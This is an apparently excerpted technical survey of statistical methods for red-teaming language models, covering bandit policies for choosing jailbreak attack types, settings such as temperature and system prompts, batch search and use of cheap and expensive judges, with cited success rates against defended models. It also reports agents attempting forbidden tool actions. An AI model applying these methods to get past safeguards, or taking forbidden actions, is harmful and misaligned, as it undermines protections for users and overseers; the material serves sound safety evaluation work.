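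Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, let the plan change from one task to the next. Their method predicts how many steps an AI agent will need to finish a task, then randomly decides whether to run the task up to that limit, with a probability that depends on earlier results and the remaining budget. It weights each observed miss by the inverse of that probability and adjusts the next prediction. In a test with 1,000 medical search tasks and an average budget of 25 steps per task, coverage stayed close to the 90% target, with tighter bounds than a simpler calibrated method. The bounds are upper limits on the time to success, but Lotan and colleagues note that the same framework can count the steps to an unsafe action.

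*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) studies dynamic budget allocation for conversations of several turns, where a tester would like to react to what the model has said so far. It is statistically valid to let the responses influence when to stop, provided that the tester makes the final decision at random and records the probabilities. For example, the tester might always continue after a response that comes close to being harmful, but continue with a probability of one in four after ten clear refusals. Each prompt that continues after the refusals then counts four times. The probability should not be too small, because at one in 100, a single late failure counts as 100 and the estimate becomes too noisy to use.

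## Choosing among settings, scenarios and attack types

So far the tester has chosen only which prompt to send and how often. The tester can also vary the temperature, the system prompt, the test scenario an agent faces, and the *attack type*, which is a general way of presenting a harmful request to make compliance more likely. A tester usually has between three and a hundred such options and can use each of them many times. Dividing trials among them is a *bandit* problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Each option is an *arm* with its own unknown success rate, where success means a harmful response, and the tester can learn the rate only by trying the arm.

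### How a bandit differs from active search

In active search, each query uses up an item, so the policy has to use results from similar items to predict where the next positive might be. In a bandit problem, an arm stays available after it is tried, so if an attack type works on one request, the tester can use it again on the next. The attack type's past results are the main evidence about how well it will do, so a bandit policy can work without any measure of similarity between arms.

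Bandit theory also uses another measure, *regret*, the expected number of successes lost by not using the best arm from the start. If the best arm succeeds with probability μ*, and *T* trials produce *S* successes on average, the regret is *T*μ* − *S*. For example, if the best attack type works 40% of the time and a tester averages 31 successes in 100 trials, the regret is 9. A policy with low regret finds the best arm and stays with it, so it suits a tester who wants many harmful responses better than one who wants to find many different weaknesses.

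The two problems overlap when each trial applies an attack type to a new request, because successes from the same arm are then different prompts. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a bandit that is even closer to active search. Its arms are combinations of instructions, and it blocks each combination that succeeds, so it has to look for similar ones that might also work.

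### Rules for choosing the next arm

Suppose a tester has tried three attack types. Type A produced a harmful response in 8 of 20 trials, type B in 3 of 8, and type C in 0 of 2. Type A has the highest success rate so far, but the tester knows little about B and almost nothing about C.

The simplest rule is *epsilon-greedy*. With probability 1 − ε, the tester uses the arm with the highest observed success rate, and otherwise picks an arm at random. If ε is 0.1, type A has about a 93% chance of getting the next trial, and B and C have about 3% each. The rule treats B and C alike, although B looks much more promising. It also never stops exploring, so C would keep getting about 3% of the trials even after 200 failures.

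The *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's observed rate:

score of arm *i* = observed rate + *c* · √(ln *n* / *nᵢ*),

where *n* is the total number of trials, *nᵢ* is the number on arm *i*, and *c* sets the strength of the bonus. The tester always uses the arm with the highest score. The bonus shrinks as an arm gets more trials and grows slowly while the tester uses other arms.

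Under *Thompson sampling*, the tester describes each arm's success rate with a beta distribution, draws one random value from each distribution, and uses the arm with the highest draw. Each distribution starts as Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely. Each harmful response then adds 1 to the first parameter of that arm's distribution, and each harmless one adds 1 to the second.

| Attack type | Harmful responses | Chance of being chosen, epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | UCB score (*c* = 2) | Distribution for Thompson sampling |
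|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 20 | 93% | 1.22 | Beta(9, 13), mean 0.41 |
| B | 3 of 8 | 3% | 1.68 | Beta(4, 6), mean 0.40 |
| C | 0 of 2 | 3% | 2.61 | Beta(1, 3), mean 0.25 |

UCB chooses C because its success rate is still very uncertain after only two trials. Thompson sampling chooses the type with the highest random draw. If the draws are 0.38 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.21 for C, the tester uses B. A harmful response then changes B's distribution from Beta(4, 6) to Beta(5, 6) and raises its mean from 0.40 to 0.45, while a harmless one changes it to Beta(4, 7) and lowers the mean to 0.36. Type C could still be chosen later, since 22% of its draws exceed 0.4, but that share falls with each further harmless response to C.

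All of these rules learn slowly when harm is rare. At the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, distinguishing an arm that succeeds 40% of the time from one that succeeds 20% of the time takes about 80 trials of each. Distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 of each. The published comparisons mostly come from models and attacks with high success rates, where a few hundred trials are enough to learn something.

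### Comparisons on attack types

In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition in which some teams attacked AI coding assistants that other teams had hardened. They used seven attack types, which differed in how a conversation led up to a harmful request and whether it adapted to the model's replies. In offline tests, they first ran 200 conversations, split evenly among the types in round-robin order, and then let one of four planners allocate another 200. The table shows the success rate of the second 200.

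| Tested model | Round-robin | Thompson sampling | UCB | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29% | 70.5% | 65.5% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 84% | 84% | 85% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80% | 87% | 87.5% | 85% |

The gain is clear only on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, where Thompson sampling had a lift of 2.4. On the other two models, the gains of 5 to 7.5 percentage points are about as large as chance could produce with 200 conversations per planner. There was also less to gain on those models. On Llama, the best attack type succeeded 93% of the time under round-robin, so even a planner that used it from the start would have had a lift of only about 1.2. An adaptive planner helps most when the arms differ a lot, as they presumably did on Claude.

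These figures leave out the probing stage, which did not count towards the teams' scores. The gain on Claude is smaller if probing is included, as it would be for a tester paying for every query. Assuming that the probing conversations also succeeded 29% of the time, the success rate over all 400 conversations is about 50%, a lift of 1.7.

Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the competition because it spread its trials more evenly. On Llama, epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.3 used one attack type in 147 of its 200 conversations. Thompson sampling used the same type in 121 and left two others unused, while UCB used no type in more than 57. Some of this evenness comes from setting *c* to 2, and a smaller *c* would have concentrated the trials more. After 400 conversations, an attack type with 40 trials gets a bonus of 0.77 and one with 80 trials gets 0.55. This gap of about 0.2 is larger than most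 of the differences in success rate between the types.

The same bonus was a disadvantage when they added a second planner to choose among ten categories of harmful goal. This planner learned separately for each of five attack types, so it had to estimate 50 success rates, and UCB's allocation stayed almost uniform. UCB succeeded in 85% of conversations, compared with 84% for round-robin and 87.5% for epsilon-greedy, which they adopted for this planner.

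A judge's mistakes do more damage in a bandit than in a fixed test. If one attack type tends to produce harmless responses that the judge flags as harmful, that type looks successful and the bandit gives it more of the query budget. To limit this, Horal and colleagues used a judge for malicious code whose flags were correct about 88% of the time, although it missed a quarter of the malicious responses. They rejected another judge that caught 99% of them because only 63% of its flags were correct.

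*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the bandit separately from the effect of better attack prompts. The bandit chose among ten writing styles, and a language model wrote the prompts, using a small add-on trained for each style. Against Llama 3.1 8B, with one attempt per request, choosing styles at random succeeded on 38.5% of the 104 test requests without the add-ons, and epsilon-greedy choice raised this to 50.9%. With the add-ons, the rates were 55.8% and 58.7%. The bandit's gain was therefore 13 requests without the add-ons and only three with them. Success was judged by looking for refusal phrases, a method that can badly overstate it.

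They suggest using a bandit's choices to diagnose a model's vulnerabilities, since the styles it uses most should be the ones to which the model is most vulnerable. But when they ran both UCB and epsilon-greedy on four models, the two policies had the same most-used style on only one of them. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, one style got 71% of the trials under epsilon-greedy and only 10% under UCB. An early lucky success can lead epsilon-greedy to stay with a style, so the number of trials is a poor measure of vulnerability. A tester who wants a diagnosis should compare success rates, with their confidence intervals, after giving every style a minimum number of trials.

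### Starting from old success rates

Testers often have results from an earlier model or test, which they can use instead of starting every arm at Beta(1, 1). *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) measures how much such results help. The researchers had a fixed library of 30 published attacks and each attack's success rate on 50 harmful requests. They then tried up to five attacks on each request in a separate set, moving on after the first success. As in active search, they didn't return to a request once they had moved on, but they could reuse the attacks on the next one.

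They compared four ways of ordering the attacks. The first used historical success rates. The second gave a language model those rates and descriptions of each attack and the tested model, then asked it to rank the attacks for each request. The third, Thompson sampling, started from the historical rates and updated them after each request. The fourth combined the language model's ranking with feedback from earlier requests.

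For Thompson sampling, they turned a historical rate *r* into the starting distribution Beta(5*r* + 1, 5(1 − *r*) + 1), which gives the old results the weight of five trials. An attack with a historical rate of 80% starts at Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 0.71. If it then fails on ten new requests, its distribution becomes Beta(5, 12), with a mean of 0.29. If they had counted all 50 old results, the attack would have started at Beta(41, 11), and ten failures would have lowered its mean only from 0.79 to 0.66. The low weight lets a policy quickly abandon an attack that used to work well but no longer does.

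The researchers tested GPT-5.2 without a defence and with three defences. Backtranslation tries to reconstruct what the user really wants, SmoothLLM checks whether the model's behaviour holds up when the prompt changes slightly, and Llama Guard is a separate model that detects harmful content. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded, and the second is the share on which at least one of the first five did.

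| Defence | Historical rates | Language-model ranking | Thompson sampling | Language-model ranking with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% / 77% | 39% / 79% | 43% / 78% | 44% / 80% |
| Backtranslation | 12% / 62% | 31% / 67% | 25% / 62% | 39% / 67% |
| SmoothLLM | 27% / 51% | 27% / 54% | 26% / 55% | 28% / 55% |
| Llama Guard | 3% / 19% | 5% / 28% | 5% / 25% | 14% / 35% |

Without a defence, all four methods did about equally well within five attempts. They differed when a defence changed which attacks worked. With Llama Guard in place, the historically most successful attack dropped out of the top ten, and the one previously ranked seventh became the best. Following the old ranking then succeeded on only 19% of requests, while the method that combined a language model's ranking with feedback succeeded on 35%.

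#### When old rates mislead

The old rates were still very valuable when conditions had not changed. Without them, the historical method tries attacks in random order, and its success rate within five attempts on undefended GPT-5.2 falls from 77% to 19%. Thompson sampling's rate falls only from 78% to 64%, because it learns from the new results. But on Gemma-4-26B, an easier target, Thompson sampling succeeded at the first attempt on 50% of requests, compared with 59% for the old ranking, because some of its random draws put weaker attacks first.

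Old success rates mislead most when the order of the arms has changed. If a new model resists every attack equally well, all the rates fall but the ranking remains useful. A new filter or a round of safety training usually targets particular attacks, often the ones that worked best before. Defences can adapt quickly. Horal and colleagues refined their attacks between the second and third tournaments of a competition, but their success rate still fell from about 35% to 12% as the defending teams adapted.

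Chance also distorts an old ranking. With 50 requests per attack, an observed rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The top attack in a list of 30 probably ranks first partly by luck, and its observed rate will tend to fall in the next test even if nothing has changed. A tester can guard against both problems by giving old results a low weight and trying several of the leading attacks before relying on any one.

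### Scenarios with different stakes

Arms can differ in how much their failures matter as well as in how often they fail. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) studied this with 70 scenarios in which an AI agent based on GPT-4o handled requests from a simulated airline customer. A failure was any departure from the correct actions and final state, so most failures were ordinary mistakes rather than harmful behaviour. They gave each scenario a fixed impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for irreversible actions, and aimed to maximise the total score of the failures found.

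The experiment used 824 recorded trials, between 6 and 17 per scenario, and tested each policy by replaying these results in 30 random orders. Under uniform allocation, the tester works through the scenarios in turn. A simple risk-aware rule scores each scenario by multiplying its impact by its observed failure rate. It chooses the highest-scoring scenario 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Untried scenarios are given a failure rate of 100%, so the rule starts with the high-impact ones.

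Their main policy is *contextual Thompson sampling*. It multiplies the impact by a random draw from the scenario's beta distribution. It sets the starting point using features known before the first trial, such as whether the task involves a payment. After every trial, a logistic regression on all results so far predicts each scenario's failure probability, and this prediction counts as two extra trials. If the prediction is 60% for an untried scenario, the distribution is Beta(1 + 2 × 0.6, 1 + 2 × 0.4), or Beta(2.2, 1.8), with a mean of 0.55. One failure raises the mean to 0.64, ignoring the small change in the prediction itself.

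| Policy | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 62.2 | 124.1 | 372.3 | 858.0 |
| Simple risk-aware rule | 205.3 | 382.1 | 830.1 | 1,056.2 |
| Thompson sampling without features | 204.5 | 365.1 | 908.4 | 1,054.0 |
| Contextual Thompson sampling | 215.4 | 374.7 | 906.2 | 1,053.6 |
| Best possible | 250.0 | 470.0 | 1,006.0 | 1,057.0 |

At 50 trials, contextual Thompson sampling scored about 3.5 times as much as uniform allocation. The simple rule achieved 93% of that gain, and at 100 trials it scored slightly higher than Thompson sampling, though the difference could be due to chance. Thompson sampling clearly outscored the simple rule at 300 and 500 trials. The scenario features helped only in the first 100 trials, before most scenarios had results of their own.

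The advantage over uniform allocation shrank from a factor of 3.5 at 50 trials to 3.0 at 100, 2.4 at 300 and 1.2 at 700. Some of this decline is unavoidable in a replay, because a policy that has used 700 of the 824 recorded trials has skipped only 124. In live testing, a good arm would never run out, so the advantage would probably shrink more slowly.

Much of the factor of 3.5 comes from the impact scores. The reported costs imply that contextual Thompson sampling found about 44 failures in its 50 trials and uniform allocation about 22. That is about twice as many failures, with an average impact of 4.9 instead of 2.9. Uniform allocation also found failures in over 40% of its trials, while the harms that safety testers look for are much rarer.

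The score counts every repeat of the same failure. Uniform allocation ran 50 different scenarios once each, so its 22 or so failures all came from different scenarios. The adaptive policy's 44 could have come from a few scenarios that failed repeatedly. A tester who wants to know which scenarios fail may learn more from the uniform policy. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury note that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones. One remedy is to reduce a scenario's impact score after each failure, or to set it to zero after the first if one example is enough.

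### Prompts and settings together

A prompt's failure probability can vary with the temperature and system prompt, so the tester has to choose these settings together with the prompt. With 1,000 prompts and 12 settings, such as four temperatures under each of three system prompts, there are 12,000 combinations, or cells. Sampling every cell 150 times would take 1.8 million responses.

The tester can save most of these by assuming that prompts and settings act separately. Let *pᵢⱼ* be the failure probability of prompt *i* under setting *j*. An *additive model* on the log-odds scale is

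ln[*pᵢⱼ* / (1 − *pᵢⱼ*)] = μ + *aᵢ* + *bⱼ*,

where μ is an overall level, *aᵢ* shows how risky the prompt is, and *bⱼ* shows how much the setting raises or lowers the risk. This model has 1,011 free parameters instead of 12,000. A harmful response to a prompt under one setting raises its estimated risk under all 12, and every result under a setting, whatever the prompt, helps to estimate that setting's effect.

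Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds. If a system prompt triples the odds of a harmful response, a prompt with a 2% probability of failure now has a 5.8% probability, and one with 20% now has 43%. The log-odds scale keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1, which adding percentage points would not.

At first, most prompts will have produced no harmful responses, so an ordinary logistic regression would estimate their *aᵢ* as minus infinity. The tester therefore needs a prior that pulls the estimates towards a plausible value. A surrogate based on the prompts' wording can supply that value, so the additive model can extend the methods of the earlier sections to several settings.

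If the additive model is right, the choice of setting becomes easy. The setting with the highest *bⱼ* is the most likely to produce a harmful response for every prompt, so a tester who only wants to find failures should identify it early and use it for the rest of the search. That is a bandit problem with 12 arms. A joint search over all the cells is worth the trouble only if the best setting differs from prompt to prompt, which statisticians call an *interaction*. (A tester may also need to cover a setting because customers use it, however few failures it produces.)

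#### What temperature does

Studies differ on how much temperature changes average harm rates. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports rates for nine open models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The largest change was five percentage points. Most models became slightly more harmful as the temperature rose, but Qwen3-8B's harm rate fell from 86.7% to 84.2%. These models gave harmful responses to 53% to 94% of the prompts, so the results may not carry over to models that rarely fail.

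*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that the harm rates of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, rose sharply on one set of attack prompts once the temperature went above 0.8. The rates also tended to rise, but more gently, when the models could sample from a wider range of words.

Responses to individual prompts can change even when the average is stable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four small open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. Each response was labelled as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label varied between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6%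 at temperature 1, yet full compliance was least common at temperature 1.

One explanation is that raising the temperature moves failure probabilities towards the middle. A prompt that the model always refuses at temperature 0 may sometimes succeed at temperature 1, and one that always succeeds may sometimes fail. The additive model can't represent this, because it moves every prompt in the same direction. A better form would be *mⱼ* + *sⱼaᵢ*, which gives each temperature its own level *mⱼ* and multiplier *sⱼ*. This adds only one parameter per setting.

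The best temperature also depends on how many times the tester plans to sample. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) gives results for plain harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. With one response per request, temperature 0 succeeded on 16% of requests, while temperatures of 0.7 and 1 each succeeded on 12%. With 1,000 responses, temperature 0.7 succeeded on 61% and temperature 1 on 71%. Repeating a query at temperature 0 mostly returns the same answer, so a tester who samples repeatedly needs a higher temperature.

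Other sampling settings have received less attention. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) found more failures in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with top-k sampling, which limits the model to a fixed number of the most likely words, than with top-p sampling, which limits it to the most likely words that together make up a fixed share of the probability.

#### What system prompts do

System prompts can greatly change harm rates. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models access to simulated tools and asked them to do things that workplace rules forbade. They left the system prompt neutral, added a safety reminder, or added encouragement to use the tools. GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden action in 69% of cases with the neutral prompt, 27% with the reminder and 84% with the encouragement. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 20%, 5% and 26%.

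Five of the six models followed this order. The exception, DeepSeek V3.2, attempted forbidden actions in 79% of cases with the neutral prompt but 50% with the encouragement, mainly because it used the tools less often when told to use them more. Estimates of *bⱼ* from one model can therefore have the wrong sign for another. Cartagena and Teixeira also found a reversal within a single model. When the user's request named the tools explicitly, GPT-5.2 attempted forbidden actions 21 to 29 percentage points more often in three of the domains and 19 points less often in human resources. The user's wording is not a setting, but this kind of interaction would make an additive model fail.

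Other results are more favourable to the additive model. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with eight families of system prompt. They separated a model's general willingness to refuse from its ability to refuse harmful requests while answering safe ones. The system prompts mostly changed willingness. All 13 models were more willing to refuse when the system prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. In their statistical model, a change in willingness moves harmful and safe requests by the same amount on a scale much like log-odds, as an additive model assumes. But the result covers two broad groups of requests, and individual requests within each group could still move by different amounts. They also tested the three most capable models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

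*PsychoSafe* (2026) allows a rough check of an additive model on smaller groups. One system prompt lowered a model's compliance from 59.3% to 46.2% for requests that used a logical argument, from 45.2% to 35.0% for those that cited evidence, and from 49.4% to 42.4% for those that misrepresented the situation. The odds of compliance fell by 41%, 35% and 25% respectively. An additive model with a single average effect would predict compliance of 49%, 35% and 39%, within about three percentage points of the observed rates.

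#### How far to trust the additive model

The evidence on interactions is limited. Most of it comes from small open models, and most studies report averages over prompts. Larsen's experiment is the closest to a full grid of prompts and settings, but five responses per cell are too few to estimate a failure probability of a few per cent. *SafeTune* (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is the only study here that searches over temperature, other sampling settings and system prompts at the same time, but it does so to make a model safer, and it covers one very small model and two prompts.

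Some evidence suggests that interactions can be complicated. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that the effect of assigning a persona to the model depended on temperature. With one attack method, the personas differed most at temperature 0 and became more alike as the temperature rose. With another, they were alike at temperature 0 and diverged as it rose. A statistical model with only separate effects for persona, temperature and attack could not represent either pattern.

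Differences in judging can also look like effects of a setting. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that changing the judge's instructions moved the measured harm rate of DeepSeek V3 from 13.3% to 37.5%, a far larger change than temperature caused in any of the nine open models above. A tester should therefore use the same judge and instructions for every setting and not combine effects from studies that judged responses differently.

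A small pilot can show whether the additive model is good enough for a particular search. Running 100 prompts once under each of 12 settings takes 1,200 queries. If only 1% of responses are harmful, each setting produces about one harmful response, which is too few to compare settings. The pilot should therefore use prompts that drew harmful responses fairly often in earlier tests. The tester then groups these prompts, for example by topic or attack type, and checks whether the same settings produce the most harmful responses in each group. If so, the rest of the search can use those settings. Otherwise, the tester can estimate a separate setting effect for each group, which for 20 groups and 12 settings means 240 effects instead of 12,000.

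## Batches, cheap judges and the cost of choosing

Most of the policies so far choose one query, wait for its label and then choose the next. Testers of language models rarely work this way, because a model can answer thousands of prompts at once. If each response and its label take 30 seconds, running 10,000 queries one at a time takes about three and a half days. Running them in 20 rounds of 500 takes ten minutes plus the time to choose the prompts, but the tester can act on new results only 19 times.

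### The adaptivity gap

The *adaptivity gap* is the average number of positives found by the best policy that queries one item at a time, divided by the average number found by the best policy that queries in batches with the same budget. Jiang and colleagues proved that for some pools this ratio grows at least in proportion to *b*/log *T*, where *b* is the batch size and *T* is the total number of queries. For a fixed *T*, doubling the batch size doubles this lower bound. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so it doesn't give the exact loss for a particular *b* and *T*.

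The proof uses pools in which a binary tree encodes the location of a large group of positives, and the label of each item on the tree shows which of two branches to follow. Suppose the path to the group is ten items long. A tester who queries one item at a time needs ten queries. A tester who queries in batches of 100 can't tell which branch to follow within a batch, so the two-round plan with the fewest queries is to query all 31 items on the top five levels, then all 31 on the next five levels of the correct branch, for a total of 62. A single round would require querying all 1,023 items on the tree. If the budget is barely enough for ten queries, the batch policy never reaches the group.

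Batches do much less harm in an ordinary bandit problem. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that, over *T* trials, a number of batches proportional to log *T* is enough to come within a constant factor of the best one-at-a-time regret. For 10,000 trials, log *T* is about 9. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) cites a result that needs only about log log *T* batches for the best worst-case guarantee. Few rounds are also enough for some goals with diminishing returns. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) gives a batch policy for choosing *k* of *n* items that achieves nearly 63% of the best one-at-a-time result, with a number of rounds proportional to log *n* × log *k*. A tester who divides trials among attack types can therefore use a few large rounds and lose little. A search through a pool of prompts may lose more, because the tester can use each find to decide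 where to look next.

### How batch ENS builds a batch

ENS scores a single query by its chance of success plus the highest probabilities that would remain after its label. The batch version scores a whole batch in the same way, adding the expected number of positives in the batch to the highest probabilities among the untried items, averaged over the labels the batch might receive. Calculating this exactly is impractical for large batches, since a batch of 50 has about a quadrillion possible combinations of labels, and there are far more possible batches than that.

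*Batch ENS* therefore builds the batch one item at a time. It adds whichever item raises the batch's score most, and estimates the average from 16 or 32 random draws of the labels. An item closely related to one already in the batch adds little information, so the method tends to choose less related items. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that this method produces a batch close to the best possible one, but they haven't proved it.

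A simpler method picks each item with ordinary ENS, makes up a label for it, updates the surrogate and picks the next one. Jiang and colleagues tried positive labels, negative labels, the more likely label and a random one. Negative labels, which treat every earlier pick as a failure, almost always worked best.

The nearest-neighbour surrogate with γ at 0.1 shows why imagined failures spread the batch out. Suppose each prompt in family A has one labelled neighbour, which is positive, giving an estimated probability of 0.55. Each prompt in family B has one positive and one negative neighbour, giving 0.37. If the tester simply picked the most likely prompts, the whole batch would come from A. If the tester pretends that the first pick from A failed, the rest of A falls to 0.37, and after a second imagined failure it falls to 0.28. The picks then alternate between the families. Imagined successes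 would instead raise A to 0.70 and then 0.78, so the whole batch would still come from A.

There is also a statistical reason, which applies when the aim is to find at least one positive in the batch. The second pick then matters only if the first fails, so the tester should choose it on that assumption. Jiang and colleagues showed that choosing each pick greedily, as if all earlier picks in the batch had failed, comes close to maximising the chance of at least one positive.

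### What batches cost in drug searches

Jiang and colleagues measured the loss on ten of their ECFP4 drug pools, again with 500 queries per search. The table gives the number of active compounds found, averaged over 200 searches. The batch ENS results use 32 draws of the labels.

| Batch size | Rounds | Greedy | ENS, imagined successes | ENS, imagined failures | Batch ENS | Batch ENS compared with greedy |
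|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 269.8 | 295.1 | 295.1 | 295.1 | +9% |
| 5 | 100 | 268.1 | 269.4 | 293.6 | 300.8 | +12% |
| 25 | 20 | 257.0 | 210.3 | 280.7 | 288.8 | +12% |
| 50 | 10 | 240.1 | 185.3 | 269.2 | 281.4 | +17% |
| 100 | 5 | 208.2 | 148.7 | 241.0 | 263.5 | +27% |

When the batch size rose from 1 to 100, the greedy policy found 23% fewer actives and ENS found 11% fewer. Batch ENS found almost as many actives in five rounds as the greedy policy did in 500 rounds. Averaged over all the policies, the loss grew roughly linearly with batch size, as in the theorem, but it was far smaller than in the pools built for the proof.

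Batch ENS did slightly better with batches of 5 than with single queries, perhaps because small batches force some useful exploration. The published results for the greedy policy are identical with and without imagined failures at every batch size, which is odd if the imagined labels changed its choices. So the evidence that imagined failures help comes from the ENS version.

As in the one-at-a-time searches, adding variety without a plan didn't work. Jiang and colleagues filled part of each batch with the items the surrogate was least sure about and the rest with the most likely positives. With batches of 100, even the best of the nine proportions they tried found only 172.1 actives.

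These results suggest that looking ahead helps more in red teaming, where large batches are normal, than the one-at-a-time experiments imply. This inference about prompts rests on chemistry experiments. It is plausible because the highest-ranked prompts may mostly be rewordings of one known failure, and a greedy batch would use hundreds of queries on them. But surrogates are weaker for prompts than for compounds, and the largest batch in the experiment was only a fifth of the budget.

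The number of rounds probably matters more than the batch size. A tester who sends 10,000 queries in batches of 500 has 20 rounds. The drug searches with batches of 25 also had 20 rounds, and in those the greedy policy lost 5% of its finds and batch ENS lost 2%. Keeping the early rounds small also makes sense, because their results can improve many later choices. In the last round, batch ENS picks the prompts most likely to elicit harmful behaviour.

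### Steering an expensive label with a cheap one

Chemists can often simulate a compound before testing it in the laboratory. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (Nguyen, Modiri and Garnett, 2021) studies how to use a fast, less reliable source of labels to guide a slow, exact one. Only positives confirmed by the slow source count. The two sources run in parallel, and the fast one returns *k* labels in the time the slow one takes to return one. With 300 slow queries and *k* = 5, the tester can use 1,495 fast labels before choosing the last slow query.

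Their surrogate is a nearest-neighbour model with two sets of labels, expensive and cheap. An item's probability depends on both kinds of label for its neighbours and on its own cheap label. The program gives cheap labels less weight and re-estimates that weight from the results during the search.

The policy, MF-ENS, plans as if the tester would use all the remaining expensive queries in one batch, but could first get a few more cheap labels to improve that batch. Let *p*\* be the lowest probability in the planned batch. For an item *x* outside the batch, the value of a cheap label is

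value(*x*) = the average over the possible cheap labels of max(*p*(*x* is positive, given the cheap label) − *p*\*, 0).

A cheap label is useful if it could move the item into the batch. Suppose *p*\* is 0.30 and the cheap source detects 80% of positives but wrongly flags 10% of negatives. An item with a 0.20 probability of being positive is flagged 24% of the time, and a flag raises its probability to 0.67. The label is worth 0.24 × (0.67 − 0.30), or about 0.09 positives. If the item's probability is 0.01, a flag raises it only to 0.07, which is still below *p*\*, so the label is worth nothing.

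Nguyen and colleagues simulated the cheap source by adding random errors to the true labels of the drug and alloy pools. At an error level of 30%, the cheap source misses 30% of the positives, and 30% of its positive labels are wrong. The table shows the average number of positives found with 300 expensive queries and five cheap labels per expensive query. The simple rule uses cheap labels on the most uncertain items and expensive queries on the most likely positives.

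| Pool | Error level | ENS without cheap labels | Simple rule | MF-ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, ECFP4 | 10% | 218 | 237 | 250 |
| Drugs, ECFP4 | 30% | 213 | 209 | 230 |
| Drugs, GpiDAPH3 | 10% | 197 | 211 | 243 |
| Drugs, GpiDAPH3 | 30% | 186 | 202 | 221 |
| Alloys | 10% | 279 | 287 | 294 |
| Alloys | 30% | 278 | 280 | 286 |

MF-ENS found 8% to 23% more active compounds than ENS. The gain on the alloys was smaller, partly because 93% of ENS's queries there already found positives. On the ECFP4 pools, the simple rule did no better with the less accurate cheap source than ignoring the cheap labels.

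#### From simulations to judges

In a test of a language model, a small automatic judge can be the cheap source, and a person or a strong model the expensive one. The small judge lowers the cost of judging, but it saves less than a simulation does because the tested model must still produce every response. The expensive judge should read the same response as the small one, since a fresh response might differ by chance.

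The simulated cheap source was also very accurate for a setting where harm is rare. At the 30% error level, an average drug pool had about 160 false flags among 100,000 negatives, while a small judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses would produce 2,000. A real judge's errors are likely to cluster on certain topics or styles, which makes them easier for a surrogate to learn.

The time ratio may be far higher for judges. If a person takes three minutes per response and a small judge takes one second, *k* is 180. At that ratio, the tester may as well run the small judge on every response and use the policy to choose which ones the person reads.

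A cheap source isn't always worth having. *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (2024) studied the related problem of finding the best material or molecule, and found the largest savings when the low-cost source was also informative. Its results agree with earlier work that favoured a cheap source costing about 5% as much as the expensive one. In its experimental benchmarks, about four cheap queries per expensive query worked best.

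### Splitting money between two judges

If the aim is to estimate an average, such as the overall rate of harmful responses, there is a formula for dividing the money. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, have a cheap judge score *n* responses and an expensive judge score *m* of them as well. The overlap shows how to translate cheap scores into expensive ones. The variance of the estimate is then roughly *A*/*n* + *C*/*m*, where *A* reflects the variation between responses and *C* the uncertainty in the translation. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

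*m*/*n* = √(cost of a cheap label / cost of an expensive label) × √(*C*/*A*).

Because of the square root, a judge that costs 100 times as much still gets a tenth as many labels as it would at equal cost. In the paper's example, the expensive judge costs about 16 times as much as the cheap one, and *C*/*A* is 0.45. The best ratio of expensive to cheap labels is therefore √0.064 × √0.45, or 17%. The paper used 50 expensive labels and 1,000 cheap ones, a ratio of 5%. The same money would buy about 83 expensive labels and 490 cheap ones, which would reduce the variance by 25%.

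A tester can check an existing split without the formula. In the optimal split, the translation's share of the variance equals the expensive labels' share of the spending. In the example these shares were 90% and 44%, so more of the money should have gone to the expensive judge.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived a similar rule that also shows when to do without the cheap judge. Let *V* be the variance of the expensive labels and *E* the mean squared error of the cheap ones. If the tester picks responses for the expensive judge at random, the best share is

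√[(cost of a cheap label / cost of an expensive label) × *E* / (*V* − *E*)].

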